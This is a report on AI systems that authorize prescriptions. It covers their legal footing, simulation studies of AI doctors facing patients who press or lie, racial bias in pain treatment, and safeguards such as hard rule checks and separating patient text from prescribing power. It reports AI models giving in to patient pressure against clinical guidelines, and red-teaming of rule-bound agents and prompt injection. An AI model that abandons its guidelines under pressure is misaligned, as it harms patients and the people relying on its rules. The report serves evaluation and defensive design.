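State and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Utah waived its own rules but could not waive federal ones. The pilot can continue because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, has signaled that it doesn't plan to intervene. That signal is weaker than approval, because the FDA has not vouched for the system's safety and could still decide to intervene. Utah's office accepts that the FDA keeps its authority over medical software.

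The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 would give AI prescribing a firmer legal basis. David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced the bill in the House in January 2025. It would allow an AI system to qualify as a prescribing practitioner if the state had authorized it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized it. The FDA would then have to examine each system rather than remain uninvolved. The bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, although a member could reintroduce it.

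The bill would amend the federal law on drugs and medical devices, not the Controlled Substances Act, so an AI that met both conditions would apparently still need a DEA registration to prescribe Adderall.

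## Tests of AI doctors with patients who press or lie

Utah's published results don't show what its AI does when a patient argues or lies. Researchers have studied such behavior in simulations, where one AI model plays the patient and another plays the doctor. Because the researchers choose the patient's actual condition, they know which symptoms are false and which requests the doctor should refuse.

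A patient can get a wrong decision from an AI doctor by pressing or by lying. A patient who presses might truthfully describe an ordinary backache but keep demanding opioids. The doctor then has the right facts and can approve the request only by breaking its guideline. A patient who lies invents symptoms or history, so the doctor can follow its guideline and still make the wrong decision, because the illness it is treating doesn't exist.

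### Patients who press

*SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 AI models as emergency doctors. The simulated patient asked for one of three things that guidelines advise against: opioids for a recent back strain, antibiotics for a sinus infection that was probably viral, or a CT scan for a migraine with no warning signs. The AI doctor's prompt included the relevant guideline and an instruction to be empathetic.

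In each conversation the patient used one of five tactics: expressing fear, citing what friends or other doctors had done, challenging the doctor's judgment, acting as if the matter were already settled, or citing supposed research. Every conversation lasted ten exchanges. The researchers ran each combination of request and tactic five times, which gave 75 conversations per model and 1,425 in total. Three other AI models judged by majority vote whether the doctor had agreed to the request.

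The doctor granted the request in about 36% of conversations overall, but this acquiescence rate ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the model. The table shows some of the 19 models.

| AI doctor | Opioids | Antibiotics | CT scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 12% | 60% | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 56% | 32% | 52% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 64% | 100% | 100% |
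| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All 19 models | 27.2% | 37.9% | 44.0% |

The AI doctors agreed to requests for opioids least often of the three, but still more than a quarter of the time. Peng and colleagues suggest that models are trained on a great deal of text about addiction and overdose, while the harms of an unnecessary scan appear slowly and are rarely discussed. If that is right, models might prescribe stimulants more readily than opioids, but SycoEval-EM didn't test requests for stimulants.

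GPT-5 Mini approved opioids more often than antibiotics, so the average across models is a poor guide to any particular one. GPT-5's results also show that a model can be firm about drugs and still give in on something else.

The patient's choice of tactic made little difference. Acquiescence ranged from 35.1% to 39.3% across the five tactics, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 15 percentage points or more, so smaller ones may exist. The range was wider in the opioid conversations, from 22.1% to 34.7%, but there were only 95 of these per tactic. Still, training a model to resist one kind of argument probably wouldn't solve the problem.

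To check the AI judges, two physicians independently read 95 of the conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts. One found acquiescence in 45.3% of them and the other in 44.2%. Their agreement with the AI panel, measured by kappa, was 0.957 and 0.936, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The panel was worse at noticing evasive answers, finding none, while the physicians classed 5.3% and 10.5% of the conversations as evasive.

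### What a perfect score can show

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3 Mini refused every request in 75 conversations. That doesn't mean they would never give in. If a model's true acquiescence rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 75 is:

(1 − p)⁷⁵

A model that gives in 1% of the time has a 47% chance of a perfect score. That chance falls to 22% for a model that gives in 2% of the time, and to about 2% for one that gives in 4.9% of the time. Peng and colleagues therefore report a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 4.9% for how often each of the two models gives in.

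They used the Wilson method. With zero failures in n conversations, it gives an upper limit on the failure rate of z²/(n + z²), where z = 1.96. For n = 75 this is 3.84/78.84, or 4.9%. Only 25 of each model's conversations were about opioids, so for opioids alone the upper limit is 13.3%. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,800 conversations without a failure.

At a rate of 4.9%, a service that received 10,000 unwarranted requests would approve 490 of them, even if no patient tried twice. The interval also assumes that future patients resemble the simulated one. All 75 conversations used the same three medical cases and the same AI model to play the patient, so the uncertainty about real patients is larger than the interval reflects.

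SycoEval-EM also measures only false approvals. The right answer to every request was no, so a model that always refused would have scored perfectly.

### Newer tests of pressure

Peng and colleagues ran their test in October 2025, and newer models have since replaced most of those they used. In *MedPRESS*, Joy and Farhan (2026) tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4-Mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 600 scripted dialogues. In each dialogue, the patient stated an unsafe belief and then defended it with growing force over four more messages. In a third of them, the patient demanded medication or other treatment.

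In 82.1% of the conversations about medication or treatment, the model agreed with something unsafe at least once. Across all topics, only 5.9% of the models' first answers were unsafe, compared with 58.5% after the first push, so most models could evidently give the safe answer but didn't keep to it under pressure.

The 82.1% is not comparable with SycoEval-EM's acquiescence rates. Joy and Farhan counted a conversation as a failure if any of five answers was unsafe, including answers that included a warning but still supported the patient's plan. Their models, many of them small, were giving advice, not writing prescriptions, and had no guideline in their instructions.

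In 18.3% of conversations, the model agreed after the first push, withdrew its agreement at the next message, and then agreed again for the last two. If a system sends a prescription as soon as the model agrees, withdrawing that agreement later won't stop the prescription from being sent.

With a plain prompt, telling the models not to give in reduced the share of unsafe answers from 58.0% to 43.9%. GPT-5.4-Mini did best overall, with 21.9% of its answers unsafe, but it failed at least once in half of its conversations.

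An AI doctor can reasonably change its diagnosis when a patient argues, because the patient may also mention a new symptom. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) ruled this out by giving the AI doctor all the medical facts at the start. The patient then argued for a wrong diagnosis three times without adding new facts. Across nine models and 1,391 cases, the AI doctor adopted the patient's diagnosis in 23.2% of conversations.

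The rate rose to 32.1% when the wrong diagnosis was close to the right one. Two recent models had lower rates on these cases, at 10.7% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 15.7% for GPT-5.6 Luna. When the patient claimed to have a disease the researchers made up, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted the claim, GPT-5.6 Luna accepted it 2.8% of the time, and the older Gemma-3-27B accepted it in half of its conversations.

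So newer models seem good at rejecting absurd claims but less good at rejecting plausible ones, and a false claim to have ADHD is usually plausible.

*Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a smaller test, in which users pressed false claims about ten patients' health records. Larger models accepted these claims much less often than small ones, but even GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 occasionally accepted them.

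### Why models give in

AI researchers call this tendency to side with the user sycophancy, and they often blame training on human approval. In this kind of training, people choose which of two answers they prefer. The developer trains a second model to predict their choices, then adjusts the chatbot to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree, whether or not anyone intended it, which is similar to the flaw in Cerebral's retention target.

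Some direct evidence supports this explanation. Manoranjan and colleagues cite research showing that the scoring models reward agreement, and that chatbots trained to be warmer endorse more false beliefs. *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of medical AI, cites work that found sycophancy to be common across assistants trained on human preferences. Peng and colleagues also mention that GPT-4o endorsed users' implausible claims after an update in April 2025.

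But approval training can't be the whole explanation. Most of the 19 models in SycoEval-EM have presumably had some, since it is the main way of fitting models to human preferences, yet their acquiescence rates ranged from 0% to 100%. Peng and colleagues think the difference depends on each developer's safety training, but their experiment can't confirm this because it compared finished products that differ in many other ways.

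Another of Manoranjan and colleagues' results fits the explanation poorly. A patient who expressed mild doubt but suggested no other diagnosis changed the doctor's leading diagnosis more often than most of the patients who argued for a particular disease. Overall, the models changed their leading diagnosis in 42.7% of conversations, and nearly half of those changes were to a diagnosis the patient hadn't proposed.

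An AI doctor that switches to a third diagnosis may be treating any objection as a sign that it has made a mistake, since the new diagnosis isn't what the patient wants to hear. Doing so can be sensible, because many of the cases were hard and the first diagnosis was often wrong.

Lack of medical confidence may also contribute. MedGemma-27B, a version of Gemma-3-27B with extra medical training, changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of the conversations where the patient's suggestion was close to the truth, versus 79.2% for the original model. It also accepted the made-up disease about half as often as the original.

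The evidence on model size is mixed. Earlier research on general chatbots found that sycophancy increased with size, while the recent medical tests mostly find that larger models give in less often. Peng and colleagues saw no consistent pattern. In their test, the small GPT-4.1 Nano gave in 9.3% of the time, compared with 46.7% for the newer GPT-5 Mini.

### Patients who invent symptoms

An AI doctor that never gives in to pressure can still be misled by a patient who lies. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) tested five models on 85 cases, each with 17 patient behaviors, for 7,225 dialogues in total. The simulated patient had a list of true facts about the illness and, where needed, instructions on what to distort or hide. The AI doctor could ask questions for up to 20 turns and then had to name a diagnosis.

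The table shows how often the diagnosis was right when the patient cooperated, withheld facts or invented symptoms.

| AI doctor | Cooperative patient | Patient withholds facts | Patient invents symptoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% |

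Invented symptoms lowered the five models' accuracy by 18.8 to 30.6 percentage points. Luo and colleagues tested ten kinds of difficult behavior separately, and only this one caused a statistically significant drop in every model. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which performed best with cooperative patients, had the largest drop.

Withholding facts lowered the doctors' accuracy less than inventing symptoms did. Patients who withheld facts reduced the share of key facts the doctor learned by about 8 points and accuracy by 9.9 points on average. Patients who invented symptoms reduced the share of facts learned by only 6 points but accuracy by 22.4. When patients invented symptoms, the doctors still heard most of the truth, but they also heard false symptoms that pointed to a different illness.

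Asking more questions can recover a fact the patient has held back. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek questioned cooperative patients for 17 or 18 turns, compared with 9 to 11 for Claude and Gemini. When patients both withheld facts and tried to dominate the conversation, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek lost fewer key facts than the other two models.

Asking more questions did not make up for invented symptoms. Luo and colleagues judged that false information had misled the AI doctors in 22% to 32% of dialogues, regardless of how many questions the doctors asked. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek, which held longer interviews, lost slightly less accuracy than Claude and Gemini, so long interviews may help a little. But these models differ in other ways, and the researchers didn't compare short and long interviews by the same model.

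In one case, the simulated patient had neuroleptic malignant syndrome, a dangerous reaction to antipsychotic drugs that causes fever, stiff muscles and confusion. It had instructions to deny some things and invent others, and it added complaints that made the fever look like meningitis. Four of the five doctors diagnosed meningitis, which was reasonable given what they had heard.

Claude asked which medicines the patient was taking, learned that one was the antipsychotic haloperidol, and made the right diagnosis. Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked about medicines. The question worked because the patient answered truthfully. A person trying to get a second supply of Adderall would probably lie about already taking it, but a pharmacy record like the one Utah's system checks would still show the drug. Luo and colleagues also conclude that catching invented symptoms requires outside evidence, such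 as an examination, laboratory tests or health records.

Patients can also lie and withhold facts at the same time. If the two kinds of damage were independent, the expected accuracy would be:

accuracy with invention × accuracy with withholding / accuracy with cooperation

Averaged over the five models, this is 56.5% × 68.9% / 78.8%, or about 49%. The actual figure was 40.2%, so inventing symptoms and withholding facts together did more harm than their separate effects would predict. In one case of harmless vertigo, all five models were right when the patient did only one of these, but four of the five diagnosed a TIA, or mini-stroke, when the patient did both.

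This combination is realistic for controlled drugs, because a patient who feigns symptoms also has reason to hide other prescriptions. Even ordinary patients often withhold information. Luo and colleagues cite research in which 60% to 81% of patients said they had kept relevant information from a clinician.

### What the simulations leave out

The patients in MedDialBench lied to mislead the doctor about a real illness, not to get a particular drug. A healthy person faking ADHD might be harder to catch, because there is no real illness to discover. None of the tests described here measured how often an AI doctor would prescribe a stimulant to such a person.

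The AI doctors in MedDialBench also had no physical examination, laboratory results or prescription records to check, so the benchmark measures how well a model can detect false information through conversation alone. A prescribing service with good records should do better.

Simulated patients may not lie or argue as people do. *The Average Patient* (2026) compared how real people and psychiatric patients simulated by 17 AI models answered symptom questionnaires. For the same total score, the simulated patients reported a wider range of symptoms than real people and varied less from one another. They also tended to score as more depressed than the researchers had told them to be. Such patients might be easier or harder for an AI doctor to judge than real ones.

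Few tests involve dishonest patients. *Honesty-Aware Multi-Agent Framework for High-Fidelity Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) notes that developers usually design simulated patients to be cooperative and truthful.

Peng, Luo and their colleagues also didn't use actors to put human doctors through the same conversations. The experiments on faking ADHD suggest that people can fool human clinicians, and Peng and colleagues note that patients' demands lead human doctors to order unnecessary care too. Without a direct comparison, a 27.2% acquiescence rate for opioids can't show that AI doctors are easier to pressure than human ones.

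### Doubting honest patients in pain

An AI doctor that is too suspicious would refuse honest patients. Pain is a good place to look for this problem because no test can measure it, and human doctors already take some patients' pain less seriously. *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race* (Deb and Rodman, 2024) summarizes evidence that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain compared with white patients', whatever the setting or type of pain. An AI model that learned medicine from these doctors' writing might do the same.

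The most detailed recent test, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026), gave 17 models the same pain cases and changed only the patient's race and sex, which were either stated or implied by a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white male patient showed a significant difference after correction for the number of comparisons. A less strict correction, applied to each model separately, left six significant differences, all favoring Black patients.

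The results for opioids are less certain than those for pain ratings. Young and Matthews' first study, which used only six cases, could not rule out differences of up to about 20 percentage points. Their second, larger study showed that most differences in opioid decisions were smaller than 10 points. An earlier study of ChatGPT-4 and Gemini found no differences in opioid treatment by race or sex, according to Mass General Brigham's *Generative AI Model Study Shows No Racial or Sex Differences*.

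The choice of model mattered much more. The larger study included 50 cases in which a clinician recommended a low dose of an opioid. When the patient was a white man, the models offered an opioid in 74% to 100% of their answers, depending on the model, and recommended the high dose in 6% to 93%. Young and Matthews caution that the clinician's answer isn't a standard of care, but a model that offers no opioid in a quarter of such cases is probably refusing some people who need relief.

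In a pilot, Young and Matthews also gave four models the patients' own pain ratings. The models repeated the patient's rating in 61% to 100% of their answers. This protects honest patients from being treated as if they were exaggerating, but it also means the models accept exaggerated ratings.

Other studies have found that social labels do affect AI doctors' decisions, though not always in the expected direction. *LLM-Guided Pain Management* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 1,000 pain cases, each in 34 versions. The models often recommended more or stronger opioids for patients described as homeless, Black or LGBTQIA+, which doesn't necessarily benefit them, since extra opioids carry extra risk. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-5's emergency decisions varied with such labels at least as much as GPT-4o's.

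Some of this variation may be random. Young and Matthews say that few studies check how often a model changes its answer when nothing about the patient has changed. They cite one that did, in which an AI agent answered an identical prompt differently 17.9% of the time in decisions about caution with controlled drugs, compared with 2.2% in decisions about moving a patient to intensive care.

Honest patients face a more specific danger from what earlier clinicians have written about them. *Artificial Intolerance* (2026) tested how models responded to notes that cast doubt on patients or blamed them. One note called a man with sickle cell disease who reported severe pain "narcotic dependent" and "poorly compliant". Young and Matthews report that such language made models recommend less aggressive treatment, and that even a single sentence could have an effect.

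Young and Matthews also cite a study of emergency triage, the decision about which patients to see first. Mentions of homelessness, psychiatric history or substance use led models to reorder patients in harmful ways, while mentions of race, language or insurance did not. Past substance use is a fair reason to be cautious about opioids, but not to make someone wait longer in an emergency.

This is a reason for caution about giving AI prescribers more records. A note calling a patient "drug-seeking" may only record one clinician's mistaken suspicion, and an AI that trusts it could repeatedly refuse an honest patient.

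No study described here measured false approvals and false refusals in the same test, but two of them tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which allows a rough comparison. In SycoEval-EM, by Peng and colleagues, it approved 12% of the unwarranted opioid requests. In Young and Matthews's test, it offered opioids in about 95% of its answers to cases where the clinician recommended them. This suggests that it could distinguish the two situations fairly well, although only SycoEval-EM gave it a guideline and neither test included a patient who invented the pain.

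## Safeguards for AI that can authorize a prescription

An AI doctor that refuses 98% of deceptive requests may still prescribe to a patient who keeps trying. After a refusal, the patient can start a new conversation a minute later, without booking another appointment or explaining anything to a receptionist. Safeguards should therefore be judged by the chance that any of a patient's attempts succeeds.

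### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 2%, the chance is about 6% after three attempts, 33% after 20 and 87% after 100.

Real attempts may not be independent, which can make the true figure lower or higher. Suppose an AI doctor always approves one false story in fifty and never approves the other 49. Its average approval rate is 2%, but a patient who repeats a refused story 20 times will be refused every time. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found a milder version of this in data on AI models and harmful prompts. The formula worked well for any single prompt, but average success across many prompts rose more slowly with repeated attempts than one shared value of p would predict, because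 some prompts hardly ever worked.

According to a summary by the software company Weights & Biases, government testers also found that repeating attacks on AI agents raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The tests were part of the work behind the Center for AI Standards and Innovation's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, two attempts would succeed at least once 82% of the time, so if the testers made more than two, some attacks must have failed repeatedly.

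A story that fools one human doctor may fail with the next, but every copy of an AI model judges it in much the same way. If a patient posts a wording that works, most of the next thousand people to use it may also succeed. A low approval rate for false stories in pre-launch tests therefore gives limited reassurance about the months after launch.

A company can't stop people from sharing advice, but it can limit how many attempts each patient gets. In the example above, a limit of three keeps the chance of success to 6%. A patient with ten accounts gets 30 attempts, though, and a 45% chance, so the limit works only if the company knows who is asking. The limit also burdens honest patients, who use up an attempt if they mistype a dose or forget to mention a symptom.

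No single safeguard covers every kind of gaming:

| Safeguard | What it can stop | What it misses | Cost to honest patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard checks on drug, dose and interval | Pressure, instructions aimed at the software, early refills | A convincing false history for a permitted drug | Refusal of unusual but real needs, such as replacing lost pills |
| Identity proofing | False ages and duplicate accounts | Anyone who lies under their own name | Exclusion of people without the right documents |
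| PDMP and pharmacy history | Doctor shopping | A first-time feigner, and diversion after the pharmacy dispenses the drug | Suspicion of people who have several doctors for good reasons |
| Memory of earlier attempts | A new story after a refusal | A lie that works the first time | A mistaken suspicion that follows the patient |
| Referral to a clinician | Some contradictory or implausible histories | Lies that look consistent in a summary | Delay and expense |
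| Audits with test patients | Nothing directly, but they show how often the other safeguards fail | Tricks the auditors haven't thought of | Very little |

### Hard checks on drug, dose and interval

With a hard check, the AI model can propose a prescription, but ordinary software compares the proposal with fixed rules before sending anything to the pharmacy. For a renewal, the rules might require that the drug is on a permitted list, the dose is no higher than the last one a clinician chose, and the patient has nearly used up the previous supply.

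Putting the same rules in the model's instructions would be simpler but not enough, as tests of AI agents that issue refunds and change customers' accounts show. Much like an AI prescriber, these rule-bound agents face users who try to exploit them for personal benefit (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2025, *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*). *Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models with 100 scripts of such attempts across ten types of customer service. The models' vulnerability varied a lot by type of service, and airline support was the easiest to exploit, so a good result in one job is weak evidence about another.

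*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) put six models in charge of accounts at a simulated shop. The agents' instructions explicitly prohibited what the simulated customer wanted. The customer, played by another AI model, couldn't see those instructions and changed approach when the agent resisted. The agents failed 39% of the time on average, ranging from 28% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 48% for Mistral-Large-3. The failures included both improper approvals and cases where the agent refused the prohibited request but then didn't complete a legitimate alternative that the customer had asked for instead.

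Hashemi Rad and colleagues then added a safeguard that checked each action before it took effect. Fixed rules cut the average failure rate from 39% to 31%, and a second AI model that read the whole conversation cut it to 30%. The rules had access to the shop's database but not the conversation, so they missed violations that only the conversation revealed.

Fixed rules did much better in Kamath, Zhang and colleagues' *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025). Their system logs everything a refund or airline agent does, blocks any action that would break a formal rule, and has the model try again. One rule requires the agent to identify the customer before opening an order, and another allows refunds only to the original payment method or a gift card.

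With this system, compliance rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. The agents also completed slightly more tasks (from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5).

The two sets of results are less contradictory than they look because they measure different things. The 100% figure is for compliance with rules that the developers had written into the system, so a perfect score was almost guaranteed. Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted violations that no rule covered and legitimate tasks left undone. An AI prescriber could likewise follow every rule on dose and interval and still approve Adderall for people who don't have ADHD.

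Badly written rules harm honest customers too. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) describes adding hard checks to a simulated airline agent whose booking software didn't enforce the airline's cancellation policy. When the researchers compared their rules with the benchmark's correct solutions, they found two that blocked legitimate requests. One rule treated a switch from New York's JFK airport to LaGuardia as a change of destination. A human agent would probably have noticed the mistake after one or two complaints, but software keeps applying the rule until somebody rewrites it.

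A rule against early refills would also block someone who left their pills in a hotel. Such patients need a person to appeal to, but an appeal also gives people who are gaming the system another attempt.

### Separating the patient's words from the power to prescribe

Hard checks limit what a manipulated model can do. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) go further in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, arguing that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful consequences. A prompt injection is an instruction slipped into text that a model reads as part of its work. For an AI prescriber, the untrusted text includes everything the patient types, whereas in many AI products the user is trusted and the danger comes from outside documents.

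One design splits the work between two models. A "quarantined" model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while a "privileged" model can act but never sees that text. In another, a medical chatbot condenses the patient's account into a form with no free-text answers. An AI prescriber could combine these ideas. The model that talks to the patient would fill in fields such as symptom, duration and side effects. Separate software would compare the form with pharmacy records and decide whether to renew, refer or refuse. An instruction in the patient's message couldn't reach that software, because the form has no field for it.

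This design doesn't stop patients from lying. If a patient falsely claims that symptoms began in childhood, the field accepts the claim just as it would a true one. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in software that screens job applicants, who can no longer use a résumé to give the software instructions but can still exaggerate in it.

The form resembles the questionnaires of the early online pharmacies, except that the patient doesn't see its fields. But as more patients go through the interview, they will learn which questions matter. The form can also fail honest patients, because a problem that fits none of its fields may be dropped from the record used to make the decision.

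### Evidence the patient does not supply

A rule about refill dates is not an effective safeguard if the patient supplies the date. Hard checks need information beyond what the patient reports, such as identity proofing, pharmacy records and data from the prescription drug monitoring program (PDMP). DEA's 2026 rule requires remote prescribers to check the PDMP.

Software has a clear advantage here, because a company can program it to query the PDMP every time and not proceed until it gets an answer. Human clinicians often skip the search. Minnesota requires one before most opioid prescriptions, but in 2023 clinicians who did not search the database wrote 32% of the state's opioid prescriptions (Sacarny, Avilova and colleagues, 2025, *Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Reminder Emails, Program Use, and Prescribing*). The officials who run the database have limited power to enforce the requirement,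 according to *Prescription drug monitoring program use by opioid prescribers*.

The best evidence on the effects of these searches comes from states that required them. Buchmueller and Carey (2017), in *The Effect of Prescription Drug Monitoring Programs on Opioid Utilization in Medicare*, studied ten states that introduced such mandates by 2013. They used prescription claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, to compare changes in those states with changes elsewhere over the same period. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between states and of nationwide trends.

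After a mandate to check a prescription database, the share of people getting opioids from five or more prescribers fell by 8%, and the share using five or more pharmacies fell by over 15%. Databases that clinicians could ignore had no effect. Buchmueller and Carey also looked at statins and antidepressants, which few people seek from several doctors at once, and found no change. This makes it more likely that the mandates themselves reduced doctor shopping.

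The 8% fall is relative, so for every 100 patients who would have used five prescribers, about 92 still did. Some apparently went to other states, since use of out-of-state prescribers rose by about a third of a standard deviation. Opioid poisonings fell too, but not by enough to rule out chance.

For stimulants, the effect depended on which drugs the mandate covered. *Prescription drug monitoring programs use mandates and prescription stimulant and depressant quantities* (Gunadi and Shi, 2023) applied the same method to the amounts of each drug that pharmacies, hospitals and practitioners bought from 2006 to 2020. Mandates limited to opioids or benzodiazepines (sedatives such as Xanax) had no clear effect on stimulant quantities. Broader mandates reduced the quantity of amphetamine, the drug in Adderall, by 6.2% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 10.1%).

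There was no clear change for two other ADHD drugs, methylphenidate and lisdexamfetamine. That may be because doctor shoppers mostly want Adderall, but this is a guess. The data also can't show who went without the drug. Some of the missing 6.2% may have been for patients who needed it but whose clinicians found the extra step too much trouble.

Other studies are less encouraging. *Prescription drug monitoring programs and perioperative opioid prescribing and adverse events* examined nearly 600,000 surgical cases in Medicare and found that mandates changed neither opioid prescribing nor the risk of adverse events. This is not very surprising, because a surgeon can see why the patient is in pain and has little reason to suspect a lie.

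Sacarny and colleagues ran a randomized trial with 7,872 Minnesota clinicians who had neglected the database. Within 60 days, 38.3% of those who got an email about the legal requirement had corrected the lapse that put them in the trial, compared with 11.8% of those who got no email. The quality and volume of their prescribing didn't change. But many had only opened or reactivated an account, and the share who searched at all rose by just 9.8 percentage points. The trial therefore shows that reminders have little effect on prescribing, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if every prescription required a search.

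PDMPs can also harm patients. *Opioid deprescribing*, a review of opioid policies, says they can strain trust and lead to undertreated pain. *Experiences and Predictors of Real‐Time Prescription Drug Monitoring Program Use* cites American research that found deaths from prescription opioids fell after PDMP mandates, but heroin deaths rose. Schneberk and colleagues warn that patients who are refused may turn to riskier sources. An AI that refuses a patient because of a worrying record and then ends the conversation could push them toward counterfeit pills, so it should at least offer an appointment for addiction treatment.

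The most important gap in the database is patients who are faking a disorder for the first time. If the students in the experiments on faking ADHD had gone to a real clinic, the database would have contained nothing suspicious about most of them. A clean record could even help a patient who is faking by making the prescriber less cautious. It is good evidence that the patient isn't already getting the drug elsewhere, but it can't show that the patient has the disorder.

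Identity proofing has a similar limit, because people can lie about their symptoms under their own names. It may also exclude people who lack a current photo ID or a suitable phone, some of whom would find it hard to see a doctor in person.

### Memory across accounts and attempts

Once a company knows who a patient is, it can keep a record of the requests its AI doctor has refused them. Without that record, a patient refused on Monday could return on Tuesday with a different account of the same pain, and nothing would prompt the AI to be more careful.

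A prescribing system's memory can affect its decisions. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents with long-term memory, describes two ways memory can mislead a customer-service agent. The agent may have a record of giving full refunds for lost parcels and wrongly start giving them to customers who signed for the delivery. It may also store a rumor that people who return many items are always after free goods, and then treat honest customers as suspect.

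An AI prescriber that keeps imprecise records could make both mistakes. A safer record would contain only facts, such as the date, drug, decision and reason, so that a clinician could check and correct them. "Reported no previous treatment on March 3" is more useful and fairer than "drug-seeking". Patients should be able to see the entry too, because someone whose account changes may have remembered something later.

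A customer's good history can also mislead an agent. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues had the customer first complete an unrelated, legitimate request in the same conversation, the average failure rate rose to 56%, from 39% in the original test. Showing two of the models the full policy again just before the improper request made little difference. A year of honest renewals for a blood pressure drug is very little evidence that a patient needs a sedative, so the system should judge the new request from the records, not from the friendly tone of earlier conversations.

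### What a human reviewer can catch

Companies often answer doubts about automated decisions by promising that a clinician will review them. The value of that review depends on what the clinician sees. A clinician who reads only the software's summary can notice a dangerous combination of drugs, an odd dose or a missing blood test. But the summary may leave out that the patient first said the pain began last week and later said last year, or that the AI had to ask three times about other prescriptions. If the patient lied and the AI did not detect it, the summary will repeat the false information in standard medical language.

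Paying reviewers by the case also encourages them to rush. If a company pays $5 a case, a clinician who spends ten minutes on each earns $30 an hour, while one who spends 30 seconds, as Brody did at Done, earns $600. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn more generally that tired or overloaded reviewers may approve unsafe actions, which makes asking for human confirmation a risk in itself.

Paying reviewers by the hour would help, as would showing them the conversation and the pharmacy record before the AI's recommendation. A company could also add invented cases with known errors to the queue and count how many errors each reviewer catches. These measures cost money, and patients wait longer when each review takes ten minutes, so it makes sense to save careful review for riskier drugs and doubtful cases.

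One common proposal is for the AI to refer any case in which its confidence falls below a threshold. This requires the AI to be calibrated, meaning that when it is 90% confident, it is right about 90% of the time. Calibration helps with rare diseases and ambiguous symptoms, but it is poor protection against a good liar because a consistent false history tends to make the AI more confident. Even a system that was well calibrated on mostly honest patients could become overconfident if people learned it could be fooled and more dishonest patients arrived. Referral rules should therefore also depend on facts the patient doesn't control, such as the class of drug, a recent refusal or the absence of any earlier records.

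### What clinicians would accept

*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 136 American clinicians who can prescribe. Three-quarters were physicians, and nearly all the rest were nurse practitioners. Only 23.5% supported letting an AI renew low-risk drugs without a clinician's approval for patients with no complex medical problems, and 14% supported it for complex patients. No more than about 5% supported letting an AI act without approval on high-risk renewals or on any new prescription, which would include starting a patient on stimulants.

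About two-thirds (67.4%) said they would not permit AI prescribing without a calibrated system for referring uncertain cases. When the evidence doesn't clearly favor one treatment, 71.0% wanted the referral to list the options with the AI's confidence in each. When the AI has seen too few similar patients, the largest group (46.9%) wanted the referral to present the clinical data without a recommendation. Withholding the recommendation also seems sensible when the AI suspects deception, because a hurried reviewer then has to form an opinion instead of agreeing with the AI's.

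The sample is small, and most of the clinicians came from one university-associated hospital system. LaRocco and colleagues think people with negative views may have been more likely to respond. Clinicians also have a professional interest in who gets to prescribe. But the gap between low-risk renewals and everything else is large, and it matches the limit Utah set for its first pilots.

Deception seems to get less attention than medical error in public debate. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* (Nayan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) classified 6,514 Reddit discussions of healthcare AI. The main concern was human oversight in 31.6% of them and the security of AI agents in 0.24%, or about 16 discussions.

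### Who sets the threshold and who pays for mistakes

Every system that approves some requests and refuses others has a threshold, whether or not anyone chose it deliberately. Let q be the chance that a request is deceptive, A the harm from a false approval and R the harm from a false refusal. Approving does less harm on average than refusing when:

q < R / (A + R)

If a false approval is four times as harmful as a false refusal, and a referral isn't possible, the prescriber should approve any request with less than a 20% chance of being deceptive.

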